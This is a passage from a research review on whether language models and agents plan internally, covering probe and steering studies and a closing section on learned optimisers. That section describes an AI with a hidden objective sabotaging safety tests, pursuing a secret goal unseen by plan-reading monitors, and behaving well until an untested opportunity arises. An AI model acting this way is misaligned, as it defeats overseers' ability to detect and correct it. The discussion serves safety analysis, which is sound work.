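p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much the question demands of each. σ is the same function as in METR's success curve. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 95% and 20%, the model answers correctly 19% of the time, and perfecting the stronger ability raises this only to 20%.

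Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning and structural enumeration:

- Operational reasoning is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would immediately change.
- Structural enumeration is working out which facts or actions could ever become possible, and which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan. If the only way out of a room is a locked door, having the key is such a fact.

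Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration, with regression coefficients on the logarithm of model size of 4.34 and 0.07 respectively. Chain of thought helped only with operational reasoning. If agents follow the same pattern, larger models judge single steps better but are no better at working out where those steps can lead. That would favour better execution over better planning as the reason agents complete longer tasks.

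The evidence for two separate abilities is good but not overwhelming. Adding the second ability raised accuracy in predicting held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. Huang and colleagues did not test frontier models, and they acknowledge that structural ability might emerge in larger models.

To find out why models failed structural questions, they supplied increasing amounts of evidence. The table shows how Qwen3.5-27B did on a task about which facts can become true:

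| Evidence supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| Partial: only facts that short plans can reach | 36.9% |
| Complete: all reachable facts | 70.0% |

Partial evidence probably hurt because the model assumed that any fact missing from the list was unreachable. A false list lowered accuracy by 22.8 percentage points, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the model was using the list's content. When the model had to write a program to generate the list, it scored only 35.4%, mainly because its programs described the problem incorrectly or missed some possibilities.

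Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read an enumeration but can't produce one. Their results support this for the task in the table, but not for the other two structural tasks, which must involve some further difficulty. On the task about facts that every plan needs, accuracy was 52.3% with complete evidence, compared with 53.8% for an ordinary chain of thought. On the task about which actions can ever become possible, complete evidence raised accuracy only from 6.9% to 10.0%.

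They also used probes to distinguish knowledge that a model lacks from knowledge that it has but doesn't express. A probe judged from the model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid, and they compared this with the model's own judgement. The probe was right 66% of the time and the model 50%:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

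They interpret the results as showing that the knowledge was present but unexpressed in 32% of cases and absent in 18%. But if the probe's successes were unrelated to the model's, we would expect almost the same figures, 33% and 17%. If valid and invalid answers were equally common, guessing would also be right half the time, so about half of the probe's successes could be luck. Supplying the missing information fixed 12.2% of the failures labelled unexpressed and 14.3% of those labelled absent, so the labels didn't predict which failures it would fix.

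The results for individual tasks are more informative. The probe was right 88% of the time about what an action would immediately change, so the models probably had knowledge that they failed to express. On two of the three structural tasks, it was right only about 58% of the time, so the models either lacked the knowledge these tasks required or held it in a form that a simple probe can't read. In either case, a model can recognise a valid answer to a question about planning without having a plan.

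### What researchers have found inside models

The best-known evidence of internal planning covers a single line of verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the researchers found active features (patterns of internal activity that often represent recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the last word of the line changed, but only when they intervened at the line break.

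This is causal evidence that the model chose possible rhymes in advance and used them. It also had more than one candidate, which is part of search, but this doesn't show that it predicted where each would lead and compared them. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They describe their examples as success cases, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The result shows that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it plans in general.

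Hanna and Ameisen (2026) later set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They note that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting takes no planning. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. Qwen-3 14B met this standard over very short spans. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it represented "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could often change the larger models' final rhyme by altering rhyme features, but the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better. Even Qwen-3 14B rarely planned several words ahead.

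Information about the future can also be present in a model without affecting what it writes. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the internal state at that point with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, but the other models almost never did, relying instead on the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found the same in most open models with up to 30 billion parameters.

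Over longer spans, models seem to plan little of their reasoning in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the later steps of a chain of thought. For each of the next two steps, the correct answer was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time. Probes could predict steps further ahead only on tasks with a regular structure, and the study found no precise overall plan early in the reasoning. This suggests that models work out much of their plan as they write out their reasoning. They may still consider alternatives internally, since *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models encode alternatives to the answer they give, to a degree that depends on the model and the task's difficulty.

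The evidence from agents is similar. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, a probe identified the agent's next action 41.5% of the time before the agent had written any reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. It got the next five actions all correct at most 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but this is a low baseline because a path through a maze often continues in the same direction. Unlike the next action, sequences of five or more actions became harder to identify after the agent had reasoned. Altering the agent's internal state changed its behaviour only when the researchers altered every layer of the network at once, so it is unclear whether the agent was using the information that the probes had found.

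Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that agents often fail to act on such information. They trained probes to rank an agent's possible actions by how well each would turn out. The table shows how often the probe and the agent disagreed, as ranges over three models:

| Environment | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid with hidden obstacles | 34–58% | 0.1–1.8% |
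| WebShop | 40–44% | 8–13% |

The researchers had trained the probes on the correct rankings, an advantage the agents did not have. But when they used the probe's ranking to adjust the internal state of Qwen2.5-32B, the model's average reward in WebShop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. An agent might therefore make better long-term choices than its predecessor, and appear from its behaviour to plan better, only because it acts more often on evaluations that its predecessor also had.

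Plans also seem to affect an agent's internal state only briefly. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), researchers swapped an agent's plan for another during ALFWorld's household tasks and measured how much its internal state changed. The change was 4.1 times smaller at the second action than at the first. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* gives a structural reason to expect this. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, can't carry a state forward through a long sequence of tokens without running out of layers. An agent that follows one plan for hours therefore probably has to reconstruct it repeatedly or read it from the text.

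Reinforcement learning may change a model's internals less than its improved results suggest. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared a model's features before and after training. Activating the shifted features in the original model recovered about 80% of the improvement. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the model already has. If so, an agent could become able to complete longer tasks without developing a new planning mechanism.

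There is also a reason to expect the opposite. In a model's basic training, the text always supplies the correct next word, even if the model failed to prepare for it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, so poor preparation lowers its reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this could put more pressure on models to plan. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) uses a method suited to studying such changes, examining a model's features at successive points during reinforcement learning, but its models have at most 1.5 billion parameters and play tic-tac-toe. A similar study of an agent learning to do tasks that take people many hours would be much more informative.

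### Longer horizons and learned optimisers

A learned optimiser is a model that has learned both an internal search process and an objective for that search through training. Neural networks can learn at least some parts of such a process. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work on a chess network that represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns, and on a Sokoban agent that represents the sequence of pushes it needs.

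The internal objective might differ from the one the developer intended. Arghal and colleagues, citing Hubinger and colleagues, warn that a system with such an objective could still behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that was useful to it. In an unfamiliar situation, it might pursue the wrong objective competently. A model that relies on stored habits would be more likely to do something familiar that no longer works.

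Longer horizons alone are weak evidence that a model searches internally, because fewer slips, better recovery or written plans might easily have produced them too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that frontier agents search internally, and that the observed growth in horizons had a 90% chance of happening if they do and a 75% chance if they don't. The growth should then raise their estimate only to 23%. A result four times as likely with internal search as without it would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. Such a result might be a model making good irreversible choices in many unfamiliar situations without writing any reasoning.

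An agent's ability to pursue a goal reliably for many hours matters for safety, even if the agent doesn't plan. A harmful procedure with 200 steps succeeds 13% of the time if the agent gets 99% of steps right and never recovers from an error, but 82% of the time if it gets 99.9% right. The plan could come from a malicious user, or from a bad habit that the developer rewarded by mistake, and the agent would do the same damage as if it had searched for the plan itself. A longer horizon is therefore direct evidence of how much harm an agent could do.

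But the process still affects which safeguards would work. A monitor that reads an agent's written plan may be able to stop the agent before it acts. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model that plans internally could work towards a secret goal without alerting such a monitor. Developers might find harmful habits by testing the agent in situations like those it met in training. Those tests would be less reassuring for a learned optimiser, which might behave well until it found an opportunity the tests hadn't included.
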